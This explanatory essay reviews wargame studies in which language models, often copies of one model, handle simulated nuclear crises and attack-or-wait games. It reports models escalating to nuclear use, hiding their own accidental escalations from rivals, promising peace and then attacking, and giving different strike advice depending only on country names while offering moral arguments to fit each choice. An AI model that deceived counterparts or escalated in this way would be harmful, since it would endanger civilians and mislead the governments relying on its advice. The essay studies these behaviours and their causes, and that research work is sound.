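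The two Claudes had the same weights and were given the same history of moves, but on the deciding turn they chose actions 500 points apart. Their different roles seem the most likely reason, though chance may also have contributed. Payne doesn't report forecasting accuracy separately for the mirror matches, so it isn't known whether the copies predicted each other better than they predicted other models.

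By contrast, the GPT-5.2 match ran to the 40-turn limit, and Alpha slowly lost ground but finished only 0.48 points behind. Payne reports the use of battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of games (20 out of 21), so this match was the only one without it.

Two other pairs played the same alliance scenario, which allows a rough comparison.

| Players in the alliance scenario | Most aggressive action | Length |
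|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Nuclear signalling (125) | 40 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland (575) | 19 turns |
| Claude and Gemini | Threat to destroy cities (850) | 16 turns |

GPT-5.2 was safe with a copy of itself but lost to Claude, which escalated further. A developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in self-play would have seen 40 quiet turns and missed this weakness.

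The mirror match between two copies of GPT-5.2 had no deadline, and it might not have stayed quiet with one. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It won three-quarters of the deadline games it played against other models. The mirror match is therefore poor evidence of how two copies would behave near a deadline when one of them is losing.

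Less is known about the Gemini match than about the others. Payne's counts of games imply that it had a deadline, and a footnote places it in the minerals race. But at least one of the reported details must be wrong, because the footnote quotes Gemini from turn 16, while the match supposedly lasted nine turns and the minerals race ends after 15.

### Did credibility speed up the escalation?

In Payne's mirror matches, the Claude copies escalated faster than almost any other pair, even though each had a record of doing what it said. This is surprising because deterrence theory suggests that two sides that believe each other's threats should both be careful. Payne calls the pattern a "credibility trap", in which each side takes the other's threats seriously and responds by escalating instead of backing down.

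The other two matches don't fit this account. GPT-5.2's copies had the same high credibility ratings as Claude's but never fought a nuclear war. Across the whole tournament, opponents rated GPT-5.2's announcements highly credible 52% of the time and Claude's 51%, so a difference in credibility can't explain why Claude's copies fought one and GPT-5.2's didn't. Gemini's copies had low ratings and took their first nuclear step on turn 1, before either had a record the other could judge.

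In Payne's more careful version, the effect of credibility depends on what a side is credibly committed to doing. Rivals believed that GPT-5.2 would show restraint and that Claude would fight. This version is plausible, but it implies that credibility itself explains little. Two aggressive leaders will probably escalate quickly whether or not they trust each other's announcements, and two restrained ones probably won't.

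One game per model is also too few to separate a model's tendencies from luck. If all three models were identical and each mirror match had an even chance of becoming a short nuclear war, three out of eight sets of matches would still produce two short wars and one long standoff, on average.

The scenarios also supplied some of the motives. In the Claude match, the declining power's prompt included a warning that backing down would set off challenges around the world. On turn 5, a Claude leader justified its nuclear strikes by saying that every rival would otherwise learn that pressure works. But GPT-5.2 received a similar warning about its allies in the alliance scenario and held back, so the prompt wasn't the whole cause.

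The leaders' profiles had an effect from the start. On turn 1, the Claude playing Beta wrote that its reputation for unpredictability would keep the enemy guessing. It had not yet made a move, so the reputation came entirely from its briefing. In the rest of the tournament, this sort of reasoning was more typical of Gemini.

Luck may also have helped make the GPT-5.2 match the calmest in the tournament. Eighteen of the 21 games had at least one accident, but this match presumably had none, because an accident would have pushed one side above nuclear signalling and neither side ever went above it. Each signal carried at least a 5% risk of an accident, so ten signals would pass without one at most 60% of the time.

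No model in any game told its rival that an escalation had been an accident, although the prompts suggested that it could. Rivals treated accidents as deliberate, much as Anthropic's agents mistook conflicting orders for malice. A copy that has just hidden an accident of its own should suspect that its double would do the same, and so should doubt its first impression that the double's escalation was deliberate.

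A better test of the credibility trap would keep the model, scenario and roles fixed and change only what each side knows about the other's record, for instance by hiding past announcements in half the games. It would also need newer models, since all three of Payne's have successors. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 behaved differently in Anthropic's experiment, so a successor may not handle conflict in the same way.

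### Larger samples and simpler games

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a less detailed setting than a crisis and ran many more games. In each period, two agents simultaneously chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as any agent attacked. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent were attacking alone, peace, both attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing, which is the order of payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Chupilkin ran 20 games with each of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet and a Gemini) in each of four conditions, apparently with copies of the same model as all the players in a game.

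| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, length of game unknown | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents told that there are exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 42.5% |

In the first condition, nearly all the wars began in the first period, when the two copies had read the same instructions apart from the letter that identified them. In about half of these wars, both copies attacked at the start, and in the other half only one did. When the peaceful games are included, the copies made the same opening choice roughly two-thirds of the time, and in the remaining games one attacked while the other did nothing. An agent that expected the other to make the same choice would have had no reason to attack, because peace is better than a war that both sides start. But the agents weren't told in their instructions that they were facing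 copies.

Chupilkin interprets the higher rate with three agents as a sign that more players create more uncertainty and more reason to strike first. Some of the increase, however, comes from having another agent that might attack, even if none becomes more aggressive. If every agent independently attacked 41% of the time, war would break out in 65% of games with two agents and 79% of games with three. These figures are only a rough guide because the four models differed a lot in how often they attacked.

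The games with a known end are consistent with Payne's deadline results. They are also cleaner evidence, because all the games had a maximum of ten periods and differed only in whether the agents knew it. When the agents knew, every pair went to war, after an average of 1.7 peaceful periods.

Messages prevented some wars, even though an agent could promise peace and then attack. They mostly eliminated wars in which both sides attacked at once. In most of the remaining wars, one copy attacked and the other didn't, so the messages had either reassured only one copy or also given the other an opportunity to attack.

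Copies facing the same choice can act differently depending on the names of their countries. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an enemy missile battery that is about to kill 1,000 civilians. The leader can stop the attack only by destroying the battery, which would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 played both countries in two rivalries, and only the names in the scenario changed.

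| Claude's country | Enemy | Strikes in 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | China | 10 |
| China | United States | 0 |
| Israel | Iran | 12 |
| Iran | Israel | 0 |

These copies did not play against each other, and the strikes were conventional. But if a Claude advising the United States predicted what China's Claude would do by asking what it would do itself, it would wrongly expect a strike. Reading the other copy's principles wouldn't help, because the model gave a moral argument to fit each decision and never mentioned the enemy's nationality. It argued as the American leader that killing as many civilians as it saved was proportionate, but as the Chinese leader that the same numbers made the strike hard to justify.

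The effect was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5, so it doesn't hold across even one model family. Still, two governments that bought the same model shouldn't assume it would advise them both in the same way.

### Where the escalation comes from

The best-known early experiment of this kind also used copies, although reports of it rarely mention this. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran imaginary countries that could trade, negotiate, arm themselves, invade or launch nuclear weapons. According to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, each simulation had eight nations, all run by the same model. The five models tested, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are now of historical interest only.

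All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. Because the same model ran every nation, all eight nations shared any tendency it had to build up arms, and there was no more cautious model to dampen that tendency or fall victim to it. The results are therefore evidence about conflict between copies, and may overstate or understate what would happen among eight different models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) used a similar arrangement, with one model running six nations in each of its 90 simulations.

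In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, another language model acted as referee, describing the consequences of each nation's actions. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that such a referee can cause escalation. If an agent orders an ambiguous troop movement and the referee describes it as an invasion, the other nations will respond as if it were one. Payne avoided this problem by calculating results with fixed rules, but those rules rewarded the side that escalated further.

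In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe three small wargames they ran with AI players. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, were in a crisis over a border. In the first game, the players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new battlefield nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without demonstrations. In the third, they instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

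League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game gives its players. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had attributed it to the text that models learn from, which contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, don't name their model, and acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart. Their games also differed from Payne's in having no set goals and letting players write their moves freely, and either difference could explain why the games stayed peaceful.

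Payne's tournament suggests that both the game and the model matter. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often when a game had a deadline, and in the alliance scenario, changing only the models turned a 40-turn standoff into a nuclear war. Anthropic's experiment fits League and Dawson's idea in one respect, since every agent had a fixed goal that ruled out the others' goals and every model started a fight. But the models differed in how readily they gave up the goal.

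A model that appears to be making a decision may instead be repeating a story it knows. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be reciting history. If two copies recite the same story about a nuclear crisis, they may each play the expected part, and their actions will reveal more about the story than about how the model weighs a threat. Payne's two countries were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Payne argues that the models weren't just replaying the Cold War, since they behaved so differently from one another and the real Cold War had no nuclear exchange.

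Running the same model more often won't reveal a bias of this kind. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. They propose running one scenario several hundred times with one fixed version of a model, varying whether the players have set goals and whether they choose moves from a menu. To measure the effect of the players being identical, researchers would also have to replace one copy with a different model in some games and have every pair play both sides.
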